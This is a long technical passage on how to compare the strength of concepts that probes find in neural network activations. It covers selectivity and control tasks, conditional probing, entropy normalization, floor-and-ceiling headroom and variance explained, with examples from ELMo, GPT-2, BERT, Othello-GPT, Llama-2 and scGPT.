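Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses them as a shortcut there.

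The second layer's lead in selectivity comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. The drop is evidence that the probe relied less on word identity in the second layer. It doesn't show that the second layer holds more grammar, because a layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to recover.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) turned this into a general objection in *Probing via Prompting*. Hewitt and Liang had argued that only the probe could learn a control task. If so, control accuracy should be about the same on any representation. Li and colleagues trained tagging probes on OpenAI's language model GPT-2, then on a copy with randomly reset weights. On the copy, control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with a hidden layer. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as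 the probe.

They also tested prompting, which uses no separate classifier. It trains a set of vectors to place before the text, and GPT-2 then predicts the tag as its next token. Its selectivity was the lowest of the three methods, at 19.8 points, against 40.8 for the linear probe. Yet on the reset network it tagged only 13.1% of words correctly, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe tagged 38.8% correctly. Prompting therefore appears to learn the most by itself when judged by the control task, but the least when judged by the reset network.

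An untrained network is a common baseline, and subtracting its score can change how concepts rank. The table applies this subtraction to the hidden-layer probe of Li and colleagues, again in percent.

| Concept | Trained GPT-2 | Reset GPT-2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.0 | 47.9 | 46.1 |
| Type of named entity | 88.4 | 35.9 | 52.6 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 87.1 | 78.3 | 8.7 |
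| Role of a phrase in an event | 84.1 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| Type of phrase | 82.1 | 45.2 | 36.9 |

Shared reference drops from third place to last. Always giving the more common answer already scores 78.3% on that task, so no network could gain more than 21.7 points over that baseline. Named entities overtake parts of speech, but with the prompting method, parts of speech stay ahead by 81.1 points to 77.9.

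### What fails to cancel between two concepts

Hewitt and Liang found that their simple probes are far more selective for parts of speech (26.0) than for attachment (6.6), but they did not ask whether the two numbers are comparable. A random tag is one of 45 and carries up to 5.5 bits, while a random attachment behavior is one of three and carries 1.6 bits. The attachment control is therefore easier to guess and gives the probe less to memorize.

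The number of labels alone can change a probe's selectivity. Suppose a probe has memorized the random labels for 60% of the words in the test text and guesses the rest. With two equally common labels, half of its guesses are right and it scores 80% on the control task. With 45 equally common labels, it scores 61%. If the probe is 95% accurate on both real tasks, its selectivity is 15 points for the two-label concept and 34 points for the 45-label concept.

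Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, worked out what the subtraction contains when researchers measure it in log-loss. If Y is the real label, C the control label, R the representation and e the probe error, their three-part formula for log-loss gives

loss(C) − loss(Y) = [H(C) − H(Y)] + [I(Y; R) − I(C; R)] + [e(C) − e(Y)]

Zhu and Rudzicz wanted to choose between probes for a single concept, so the two entropies are constants. They also treat I(C; R) as a constant because they take random labels to be independent of the representation. This leaves the information about the concept and the difference between two errors.

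Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that choosing probes by selectivity gives much the same result as choosing them by a criterion from Pimentel and colleagues that randomizes the representation instead of the labels. The evidence is weak, because across more than 10,000 probe settings the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion correlate just as poorly.

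When the comparison is between two concepts, the entropies are no longer constants, because each concept has its own labels. The independence assumption also fails. A control label is a function of the word, and the representation identifies the word, so I(C; R) equals H(C). If the text also determines the real label, I(Y; R) equals H(Y), and the first two brackets add up to zero. Only the errors are left, and for two concepts the difference in selectivity, in bits, is

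[e(C₁) − e(C₂)] − [e(Y₁) − e(Y₂)]

The second bracket measures how much harder one concept is to read from the activations than the other, which is the comparison researchers want. The first bracket shows which set of random labels was harder to memorize. If both concepts have the same number of labels, in the same proportions, on the same texts, the first bracket is close to zero and selectivity ranks the concepts in the same order as plain log-loss. If the first bracket is large enough to change the ranking, the change comes from the control labels, not from how the network represents either concept.

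Concepts with different guessing rates need some correction, but subtracting control accuracy gives them different maximum scores. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains small networks on three artificial tasks, with control accuracies of about 0.50 for parity (whether a count is odd or even), 0.24 for nested brackets and 0.18 for S₃ (the possible orders of three objects). The probes are practically perfect on parity and brackets, and their lowest accuracy on S₃ is 0.938. Subtracting the controls gives 0.50 for parity, 0.758 for brackets and 0.761 for S₃, which ranks S₃ first even though its result is the least accurate, and parity last.

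Dividing the probe's error by the control's error, instead of subtracting, puts parity back above S₃. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this for its regression tasks with a measure called probe error reduction, which is 1 minus that ratio. For these accuracies, it is about 1 for parity and 0.93 for S₃.

Matching the label proportions does not make selectivities comparable either. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts through the training of two Pythia models and drew each concept's control labels from the distribution of its real labels. Selectivity was negative throughout for two concepts, the distance from a word to its head and the word's depth in the grammatical tree. Both depend on context, so memorizing a random label for each word was easier for the probe than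 predicting the real one. For statistics about how often word sequences occur, training and test data shared no sequences, so the control probe's R-squared was below zero, and subtracting it raised selectivity above the raw score.

Wang and colleagues use these numbers to follow each concept over time, not to rank concepts. The control scores barely changed during training, so for many concepts the selectivity curve is almost the raw curve shifted up or down. With raw scores, their finding about when the model learns each concept would have changed for only one of the 12 concepts in each model.

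Selectivity is more dependable as a filter. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probes vectors that make a language model perform a given task, and counts a prediction as correct if the right answer is among the probe's top ten. On the base version of Llama, the probe scored 0.82 for the color of an object, compared with 0.88 for the control, and 0.40 for the capital of a country, compared with 0.13 for the control. The dataset has only about eight colors, so a probe can list them all without using the vector. Rejecting the color result is therefore correct, but it doesn't mean Llama represents capitals more strongly than colors. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check in their 2026 survey, and they interpret a low value to mean that we cannot tell what the probe has used.

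A control task is informative only if something the probe could memorize recurs in the test data. In the experiments of Abdelwahab and colleagues, each text about ambition or democracy appears only once, so memorizing random labels for the training texts would not help on the test texts. Control accuracy would be about 50% for every balanced concept, and subtracting 50 from each score would not change the ranking. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how models count the characters in words, leaves out control tasks for a similar reason, since its training and test words do not overlap.

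### What a layer adds to the words

Another approach keeps the real labels and subtracts the score a probe achieves on a simpler representation, usually the network's word embeddings. Both scores use the same labels, so the label entropy cancels within each concept.

Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT's vectors left 0.16 bits less uncertainty than fastText's about part of speech in English, and 0.55 bits less about the dependency label. The gain was larger for dependency labels in all eleven languages. But fastText left only 0.39 bits of uncertainty about English parts of speech, so the gain there would have been smaller even if BERT had removed all of it. The ranking does show that context can add more information about dependency labels than about parts of speech, which is largely a fact about English.

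Plain subtraction is also flawed when the two representations encode different information. A layer might encode the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Since most words are not ambiguous, a probe on this layer would do worse than one on the word embeddings. The difference would be negative even though the layer encodes exactly the information the embeddings lack.

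Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solved this by giving the baseline to both probes. If B is the baseline and R the layer, they compute

score([B; R]) − score([B; 0])

The first probe receives the two vectors joined together, and the second receives the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The layer then loses nothing for lacking what the baseline already supplies, and gains nothing for repeating it. With log-loss as the score, the result estimates conditional usable information:

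I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Conditional probing gives a better answer to the question about ELMo's two layers. With plain subtraction, the first layer adds 0.20 bits of information about coarse parts of speech and the second adds 0.16. With conditional probing, the first adds 0.22 and the second adds 0.20. The first layer still ranks higher, whereas selectivity ranks the second higher. But the first layer's lead is half what it was with plain subtraction.

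In RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers above its word embeddings, plain subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already in the embeddings fades, while the part that comes from context remains usable much deeper into the network. Conditioning made the results for dependency labels more alike across layers, but it did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

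The method works best for comparisons like these, of one concept across layers. Hewitt and colleagues also report figures for different concepts in the same layer. ELMo's first layer adds 1.00 bits of information about dependency labels and 0.22 bits about parts of speech. Both numbers have a clear meaning, but neither can exceed the uncertainty that remains once the word embeddings are known, and that limit differs between the concepts.

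### Controls for position

Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcuts their data might contain. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that reason in writing before they answer. They copied the activations at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled an activation vector "recovering" if copying it made the model answer correctly in the second run. Linear probes predicted this label on 25 tasks with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

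The possible shortcut here is position, because vectors from early in the reasoning work more often than later ones. A probe could detect how far along the reasoning is and predict the usual success rate at that point. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built two controls:

- The origin control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by working out the position.
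- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. Every position keeps its success rate, and a probe can do no better than predict that rate.

On Llama, the origin control had an average AUROC of 0.62 and the within-position control 0.55, both far below the real probes' scores. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 25 tasks in both models. This is good evidence that most of the probes detect more than position, although the margin was only 0.04 for Qwen on questions about causes.

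Every label in this study is yes-or-no and AUROC has the same chance level throughout, so the number of labels cannot distort the comparison between tasks. Subtracting a control still reverses the order of two tasks on Llama. The probe for multistep arithmetic has a higher AUROC (0.88) than the probe for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (0.77). After subtracting the origin control, multistep arithmetic scores 0.13 and GSM8K 0.22, and with the within-position control the scores are 0.18 and 0.20. Position predicts much more of the outcome in multistep arithmetic than in GSM8K. A monitor that only has to predict which vectors will work can use position like any other clue, so raw AUROC is the relevant measure. The within-position control is the better guide for a claim about what distinguishes two vectors at the same point in the reasoning.

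## The normalization view: divide by what could have been reached

Subtracting a baseline gives all concepts the same starting point but not the same maximum. Normalization divides the gain by the largest gain possible, so 0 means the representation adds nothing and 1 means it adds as much as possible. The largest possible gain is hard to determine. One proposal is to use the label entropy. A newer one is to estimate, separately for each concept, both the largest possible gain and what simple inputs already predict.

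### Dividing by label entropy

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, needed one scale for many concepts. They probed word vectors from BERT and fastText for grammatical attributes, such as tense, case and number, in 36 languages. They wanted to know how few of a vector's dimensions a probe needs for each attribute. The number of possible values varies widely: in their data, English has two tenses and Basque has eleven cases. They therefore divided the estimated information by the label entropy:

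normalized information = (H(Y) − log-loss) / H(Y) = 1 − log-loss / H(Y)

A probe that does no better than the label proportions scores 0, and one that predicts every label with certainty scores 1.

They normalized to make estimates from different samples comparable. They also found accuracy misleading. In Latin, their probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, about the same as always guessing the most common value, and its normalized information was roughly zero.

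With only the two most informative dimensions, fastText averaged 0.306 across all attributes and languages, about twice BERT's average. With 50 dimensions, the gap shrank to 0.053. For any single attribute, the label entropy is the same for both representations, so dividing by it can't change which one ranks higher. The division matters for the average because attributes with many values would otherwise dominate it.

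*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same measure and calls it "arguably, more interpretable" because it is a percentage. The measure has no lower limit, which is unusual for a percentage. On complete BERT vectors, a linear probe averaged 0.78 over 29 language-attribute pairs, while the Gaussian probe from the 2020 study averaged −1,067. The Gaussian probe tended to be more accurate than the paper's new probes, but its log-loss was very high because it was often confident when it was wrong.

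Dividing by entropy may not remove the effect of the number of labels either. Stańczak and colleagues found higher normalized scores for gender in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two genders, than in Russian and Polish, which have three. They attribute the difference to the greater difficulty of predicting three genders. BERT might also represent gender less completely in Russian and Polish, and the normalized score can't distinguish between the two explanations.

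Both studies cite *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (Gates, Wood and colleagues, 2019) on normalization, but that paper is mostly a warning about it. Gates and colleagues sorted 1,024 items into 8 equal groups and compared this clustering with random ones that had more and more groups. The similarity should have fallen, but normalized mutual information rose. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) traces part of the bias to a symmetric normalization, which makes the score depend on the algorithm's output.

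The version used for probes largely avoids these faults because it divides by the entropy of the true labels alone and measures the loss on new data, where random forecasts gain nothing. But evidence about clusterings doesn't show that dividing by their entropies makes two concepts comparable.

Equal scores on this scale can describe very different probes. For k equally common labels, a probe with normalized information s gives the correct label a typical probability (the geometric mean) of

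k^(−(1 − s))

At s = 0.5, this is 71% for a yes-or-no concept and 3% for a choice among 1,000 words. The equal scores mean only that the probe has removed half of the uncertainty in each case.

Dividing can also change the ranking. Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT's vectors remove more bits of uncertainty about dependency labels than about parts of speech in every language, but also leave more uncertainty about dependency labels. Dividing their estimates by the label entropies gives the following shares of uncertainty removed.

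| Language | Part of speech | Dependency label |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Korean | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Tamil | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Parts of speech now rank first in English, Turkish and Tamil, and dependency labels rank first, by about 0.01, in Korean.

### Labels that the text leaves open

A score of 1 is possible only if the text determines the label. Pimentel and colleagues define the label by a probability distribution for each word in its sentence, so their framework allows for labels that remain uncertain even to someone who has read the whole sentence. If S is the text, the highest normalized information that any representation of it can reach is

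1 − H(Y | S) / H(Y)

Suppose we probe for two evenly split yes-or-no concepts, "this noun is plural" and "this remark is sarcastic". The text settles whether the noun is plural. But people disagree about sarcasm, so even the best possible forecast might give the more likely label a probability of only 90%. That would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the highest possible score for sarcasm would be 0.53.

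Suppose a probe extracts 0.60 bits about plurals and 0.50 bits about sarcasm. Dividing by label entropy again gives 0.60 and 0.50, so plurals rank first. But the probe has found 94% of the information in the text about sarcasm and only 60% of the information about plurals. This normalization therefore lowers the network's score for a concept that the text leaves ambiguous.

Something similar happens with grammar when the representation covers only one word. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that "make" is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make". FastText gives the word the same vector in both, so no probe on fastText can always get its grammatical number right. A comparison with BERT should count this limitation, but it is less relevant to a ranking of attributes within fastText, where the attributes that depend most on context have the lowest maximum scores.

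The obvious fix is to divide by how well the label could be predicted from the full text instead of by the label entropy, but this requires estimating that limit.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes to estimate two reference points for every probe score. Let T be the target of the probe and I the full input that the network received. The researcher also names a restricted part of the input, O, which contains the simple cues that should not count as evidence of the network's own computation. The definitions are

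floor: ρ_O² = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling: ρ_I² = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom: Δ = ρ_I² − ρ_O²

normalized score: U_H = (R_H² − ρ_O²) / Δ

Var(T | O) is the variance left in the target once we know O, so the floor is the highest R-squared any predictor could reach from the simple cues, and the ceiling is the highest any predictor could reach from the full input. R_H² is the probe's own R-squared, and U_H is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers. For categorical targets, Garg uses accuracy instead of R-squared.

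The network computes its activations from the input, so by the data-processing inequality no probe on its activations can exceed the true ceiling. A probe can score below the floor, making U_H negative, if the network discards the simple cues.

Researchers rarely know the true reference points. To estimate them, Garg fits linear regression, a neural network and two kinds of decision-tree model to O and to I, picks the best-performing model on one part of the data and scores it on another. In two simulations where numerical integration gives the exact values, the estimates were close to them. Conditional probing uses a baseline for much the same purpose as the floor, but it has no ceiling.

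Headroom can vanish in two ways. Suppose that the target depends on O and on a hidden variable Z, and that the rest of the input, X, is evidence about Z. Garg proves that

Δ · Var(T) = E[Var(E[T | I] | O)]

The right-hand side measures how much the best prediction of the target moves when someone who already knows O also sees X. If X never changes the prediction, there is no headroom, and a probe score can't show that the network has inferred anything about Z. The two causes are:

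- Weak target sensitivity. The target hardly depends on Z, so learning Z doesn't help to predict it. The floor rises towards the ceiling. If L(O) is the fastest rate at which the target can change with Z, then Δ ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T).
- Weak identification. The target may depend strongly on Z, but X says little about it. The ceiling falls towards the floor. If the target can move by at most M as Z varies, then Δ ≤ M² I(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T)), with the information in natural-log units.

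### Equal scores and falling scores in a meta-analysis

Garg tested the method on the small transformers that pool the results of simulated studies. Each example has 32 studies of one effect. For every study, the network receives an estimate of the effect and its sampling variance σ², which is large for small or noisy studies. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that the network doesn't receive. The best weight for a study is 1 / (σ² + τ²), so a network that pools well has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter.

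The two targets were τ² and the total precision, which is the logarithm of the sum of the weights. Garg used the sampling variances as the simple cues and the reported effects as the extra evidence. Garg then tested the probes on the original kind of data, where sampling variance made up a median of 31% of a study's total variance, and on noisier studies, where the median was 71%. The table shows the results for the largest network, with exact floors and ceilings.

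| Target | Data | Floor | Ceiling | Raw R-squared | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total precision | Original | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 78% |
| τ² | Original | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 84% |
| Total precision | Noisier | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 82% |
| τ² | Noisier | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 85% |

On the original data, the two targets have the same raw score, but the probe recovers a larger share of the headroom for τ² because τ² has a lower ceiling. This ranks two concepts in one representation, but only weakly, because the standard deviations between training runs (6 points for total precision and 4 for τ²) are about as large as the gap between the shares. When Garg used only linear predictors for the probe, floor and ceiling, the shares rose to 95% and 97%.

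A linear ceiling also measures only the best that a linear predictor can do with the features Garg computed from the input. A network can compute other features, so a linear probe on its activations could in principle beat this ceiling.

The results on noisier data make a better case for normalization. Raw scores fell for both targets, and the error of the network's pooled estimate rose twelvefold. But the ceilings fell even further than the scores, and the recovered shares did not drop, so these changes don't show that the representation deteriorated. For total precision, the ceiling fell by 0.36 and the floor rose by only 0.08, so the main cause was weak identification, because the noisier studies contained less information about τ².

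A stable share doesn't mean the network still performed well. Its error was 3% above that of an ideal method that knows τ² on the original data, but about twice the ideal method's error on the noisier data. U_H measures what a probe can read from the activations, not how well the network uses that information.

The size of the share also depends on the unit. We can convert the scores, floors and ceilings from R-squared to bits before dividing, using the formula for bell-curve forecasts with a fitted width. The share for total precision is then 59% on the original data and 78% on the noisier data, and the share for τ² goes from 72% to 80%. Garg's conclusion that the share doesn't fall still holds, but in bits the share rises noticeably.

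### One target in four datasets

Garg then applied the method to scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. A gene's measured activity varies between cells partly because sequencing depth is limited (technical variation) and partly because the cells really differ (biological variation). The target combines these two sources of variation in the same way as total precision in the meta-analysis. The simple cue is sequencing depth, so the headroom is what can be learned from the measurements about biological variation.

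Nobody knows the true biological variation in real cells, so Garg randomly split each dataset's cells in half, estimated the variation from one half and gave the other half to scGPT. This way, the ceiling is not just the target recalculated from the same numbers.

| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Raw R-squared | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 57% |
| 20k donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 52% |
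| 40k lung | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 47% |
| 40k breast | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 28% |

scGPT's raw score for the target is much higher in the 10k human data than in the 20k donors data, mostly because the floor is higher there, since depth alone already predicts the target well. After normalization, the shares are only 5 points apart. Normalization keeps the four datasets in the same order but changes the gaps between them, and it shows that scGPT captures biological variation only partially in all four.

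### Othello and the choice of floor

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs, and a move can flip the opponent's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on sequences of moves and reported that probes could recover the state of each square. They took this as evidence that the network had built a model of the board. The moves completely determine the board, so the ceiling on probe accuracy is 1.

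For the floor, Garg used three increasingly detailed summaries of the moves. The simplest contains only the move number and the position of the square. The next adds information about the last few moves. The most detailed also records whether anyone has played on the square, and if so, who and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped.

Garg probed the released network for two versions of the target. The first labels each square black, white or empty. The second, from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), labels each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. The table shows the share of headroom above each floor.

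| Target and probe | Accuracy | Above position | Above recent moves | Above disc placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| Black/white/empty, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Mine/theirs/empty, linear | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black and white is right 74% of the time, while a predictor that ignores all flips is right 80% of the time. The probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network keeps track of flips, even though the probe seems to recover a third of the headroom above the simplest floor. The linear probe for mine and theirs recovers 92% of the headroom even above the most detailed floor.

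The share also depends on the kind of predictor used for the floor. When Garg restricted it to a linear predictor, the floor fell to 0.76 and the black-and-white probe's share rose from −0.30 to −0.07. A floor that approximated flips by rules of thumb would be higher than any of the three and would lower every share.

Even so, the ranking of the two targets is convincing. A linear probe reads "mine" and "theirs" far better than "black" and "white", whichever floor we choose. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other. Both targets have three labels, use the same games, and have the same ceiling and almost the same floor (0.80 and 0.81). When floors and ceilings match, U_H ranks concepts in the same order as the raw scores, so this comparison hardly needs normalization.

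Normalization matters more when the floors differ, and the ranking should then hold across several reasonable choices of floor. Garg fine-tuned TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data, to predict the gap between a molecule's HOMO and LUMO, which are two electron energies, and then probed it for each energy separately. The most basic floor used the molecule's atoms and total charge, and three more floors added shape, charge separation and other physical properties. The share was 69% to 71% for HOMO and 82% to 86% for LUMO, so LUMO ranked higher with all four floors. The standard deviations of 7 to 9 points make the size of the difference uncertain.

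### Places, dates and the missing ceiling

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that Llama-2 represents the locations of places and the dates of people and works. They gave the model the names of these places, people and works, and trained linear probes on its activations to predict coordinates or dates. Garg computed a floor from the spelling of each name by counting its sequences of two to four characters. The table shows the results for the largest Llama-2, which has 70 billion parameters.

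| Target | Floor | Raw R-squared | Gain over floor | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

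Spelling explains a surprising amount, perhaps because names in the same part of the world tend to look alike. The probes for world and US places still recover most of the remaining headroom. For New York City, the raw score is within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scores only 0.22. The New York names often contain boroughs and numbers, so these results can't show that the model has a map of the city.

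Normalization also reverses a ranking here. World places have a slightly higher raw score than entertainment dates but a lower share of the headroom. The same reversal occurs in the smaller model, where world places have a raw score of 0.88 and a share of 0.70, and entertainment dates have a raw score of 0.79 and a share of 0.75.

One reason to doubt this reversal is that the floor for entertainment may be low because of how Gurnee and Tegmark split their data. They put all of each creator's works in either the training set or the test set, so a predictor can't learn the spelling of a creator's name in training and use it in the test. A different split could give a higher floor.

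The other problem is the ceiling. Predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge of the world that the probe's training data can't supply, so Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1. As Garg notes, this can only lower a positive share. That makes the estimate for a single probe conservative, but it lowers the shares of different concepts by different amounts. A few ambiguous place names could bring the true ceiling for world places down to 0.96, and if the ceiling for entertainment dates were 1, the two shares would be about equal.

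The floor also has an unusual meaning in these language experiments. The spelling of a name contains nearly everything the model receives, so a predictor with unlimited knowledge could reach the ceiling without the network. The headroom exists only because simple predictors can't learn enough from the training examples. It measures what the model's knowledge and computation add, compared with those predictors trained on that amount of data.

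### Truth and user attributes

Marks and Tegmark (2023) found directions in the activations of language models that separate true statements from false ones. Garg's floor for their datasets uses short sequences of words and characters from each statement. The floor is close to chance on most of the datasets. But for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, wording alone predicts whether the statement is true with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score there shows little about the network.

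Testing on a different dataset removes this shortcut. Garg trained the wording predictor on the number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, where it was 49% accurate. The published probes reached 97%, which is 94% of the headroom. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations were 96% to 99% accurate on negated translations, where the floor was 50%. This is much better evidence that the models represent truth than a high score within one dataset.

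Transfer doesn't always give a usable floor. When Garg trained the wording predictor on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements, its accuracy was 0%, because the cues it had learned now indicated the opposite answer. The published probes scored 7% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for the 70-billion-parameter model. A floor far below chance would give even a useless probe credit for guessing, so in such cases Garg compares the raw scores with chance instead of calculating U_H.

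The opposite difficulty arises in a study by Chen and colleagues (2024), who probed Llama-2-Chat for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their probes were 94% to 98% accurate. Garg found that the wording of the conversations predicts the same attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy. Language models had written these conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the text contained clues by design. The probe accuracies therefore can't establish that Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user, though it may have one.

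With so little headroom, U_H is practically useless for ranking. The probe for age is more accurate than the one for gender (98% against 94%), but it recovers a smaller share of the headroom (0.11 against 0.27). Moving the floor across its 95% confidence interval changes the share for gender from about 0.45 to 0, and the share for age from about 0.33 to −1. Any error in the probe's accuracy is also divided by the headroom, so with a headroom of 0.02, an error of one percentage point changes the share by 0.5. Garg therefore relies on the raw comparison with the floor for these attributes.

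### Equal shares of unequal headroom

Even with exact floors and ceilings, whether the share is the right measure would depend on what we want to know. In the largest Llama-2, the probes for world places and for news headlines both gain 0.30 over their floors, but the share is 0.77 for places and 0.54 for headlines because spelling leaves less to explain about places. The two are equal in how much the model adds to what spelling predicts, but places rank higher in how close the model comes to a perfect prediction.

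The share of headroom recovered and the gain over the floor can also rank datasets in opposite orders. In the single-cell data, scGPT recovers a larger share of the headroom in the 10k human dataset (57%) than in the 20k donors dataset (52%), but its gain over the floor is about twice as large in the donors dataset (0.44 versus 0.21).

An equal share also does not mean that the network has solved equally difficult problems. Recovering half of the headroom could take a simple rule about word order for one concept and detailed knowledge of the world for another. U_H would be the same for both because it measures only how much of the predictable variation the probe explains.

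## The internal view: how much of the activations a concept takes up

All the scores so far depend on how well one can predict a concept's label from the activations. If probes predict two balanced yes-or-no concepts perfectly, the concepts tie in accuracy, in bits and in their share of the headroom, even if one accounts for most of the variation in a layer and the other for hardly any. Some researchers therefore measure a concept's strength by its size in the activations. This measure doesn't require choosing a probe family, and it can distinguish two concepts even when probes predict both perfectly. But it depends on the scale of the activations and on incidental details of training.

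### Predicting the activations from the concept

Variance explained reverses the direction of probing: it is the share of all the variation in the activations that we can predict from the label alone. Let h be the representation of a text, h̄ its average over all texts, and m(y) its average over the texts with label y. Then

variance explained = 1 − E‖h − m(y)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

The bottom of the fraction is the total variance of the activations, and the top is the variance that remains among texts with the same label. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) used this quantity to measure how strongly a network represents a feature, their word for a concept. They fit a linear regression from the labels to the activations on one set of inputs and scored it on another, so a label unrelated to the activations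 can score slightly below zero.

For a yes-or-no concept that is present in a proportion p of the texts, the formula reduces to

variance explained = p(1 − p) ‖δ‖² / total variance

where δ is the gap between the average representation with the concept and the average without it.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is +3 when one concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and the second is +1 or −1 depending on another concept. The concepts are independent, and each is present in half of the texts. A linear probe can predict both perfectly, so the activations carry 1 bit of usable information about each, but the first concept explains 90% of the variance and the second 10%. If the next layer multiplies the second activation by 3, each concept explains half of the variance. The probe scores stay the same, because a probe can divide its weight on that activation by 3.

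This difference is worth caring about, even though a probe can easily undo it, because it makes the first concept more robust to disturbances. A disturbance has to be larger than 3 to push the first activation across zero, but only larger than 1 to push the second across.

### An easy concept and a hard one

Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report two features of a string of binary inputs. The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard feature is the parity of four others, meaning whether an odd number of them are 1. The remaining inputs are noise. The two features are independent, each is present half the time, and each has its own output unit. The measurements come from the last hidden layer, which a single linear step maps to both outputs.

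By the end of training, the networks computed both features perfectly on new inputs. A linear probe on this layer could match the network's own output step, so it would be equally accurate for both features. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up addressed to neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. Because both features are balanced, a tenfold difference in variance means the average gap δ is about three times as long for the easy feature.

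The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, and it grew most while they were improving on the hard feature. So even if we track a single concept through training, a rising share of the variance doesn't necessarily mean the network has become better at it.

Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. The first is the order in which networks learn the features, since they learn the easy one almost at once. When the researchers trained networks on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

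The second cause is that a hard feature can be represented in several ways. There is essentially one way to copy an input, but a network can compute parity through different intermediate results, which the label "odd" doesn't capture. To include them, Lampinen and colleagues regressed the activations on every possible pattern of the relevant inputs (16 patterns for parity). The easy feature still took up much more of the activations if the network had learned both features together. If it had learned the hard feature first, the difference disappeared, and some hard features took up slightly more than the easy one.

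The size of a concept therefore depends on whether we count only the final result or also the intermediate steps used to compute it. With four binary inputs, a researcher can list everything that might go into those steps, but nobody can do this for a concept like democracy or ambition.

### Frequency, number of answers, position and architecture

The same study varied other properties of the data and the network while keeping accuracy high, including how often each feature appeared. In one experiment, the networks computed two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. The networks computed all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that frequent features receive more training updates, so the network learns them earlier. Part of the difference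 is arithmetic, because the test inputs had the same proportions as the training inputs. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones, so with equally long gaps a rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance.

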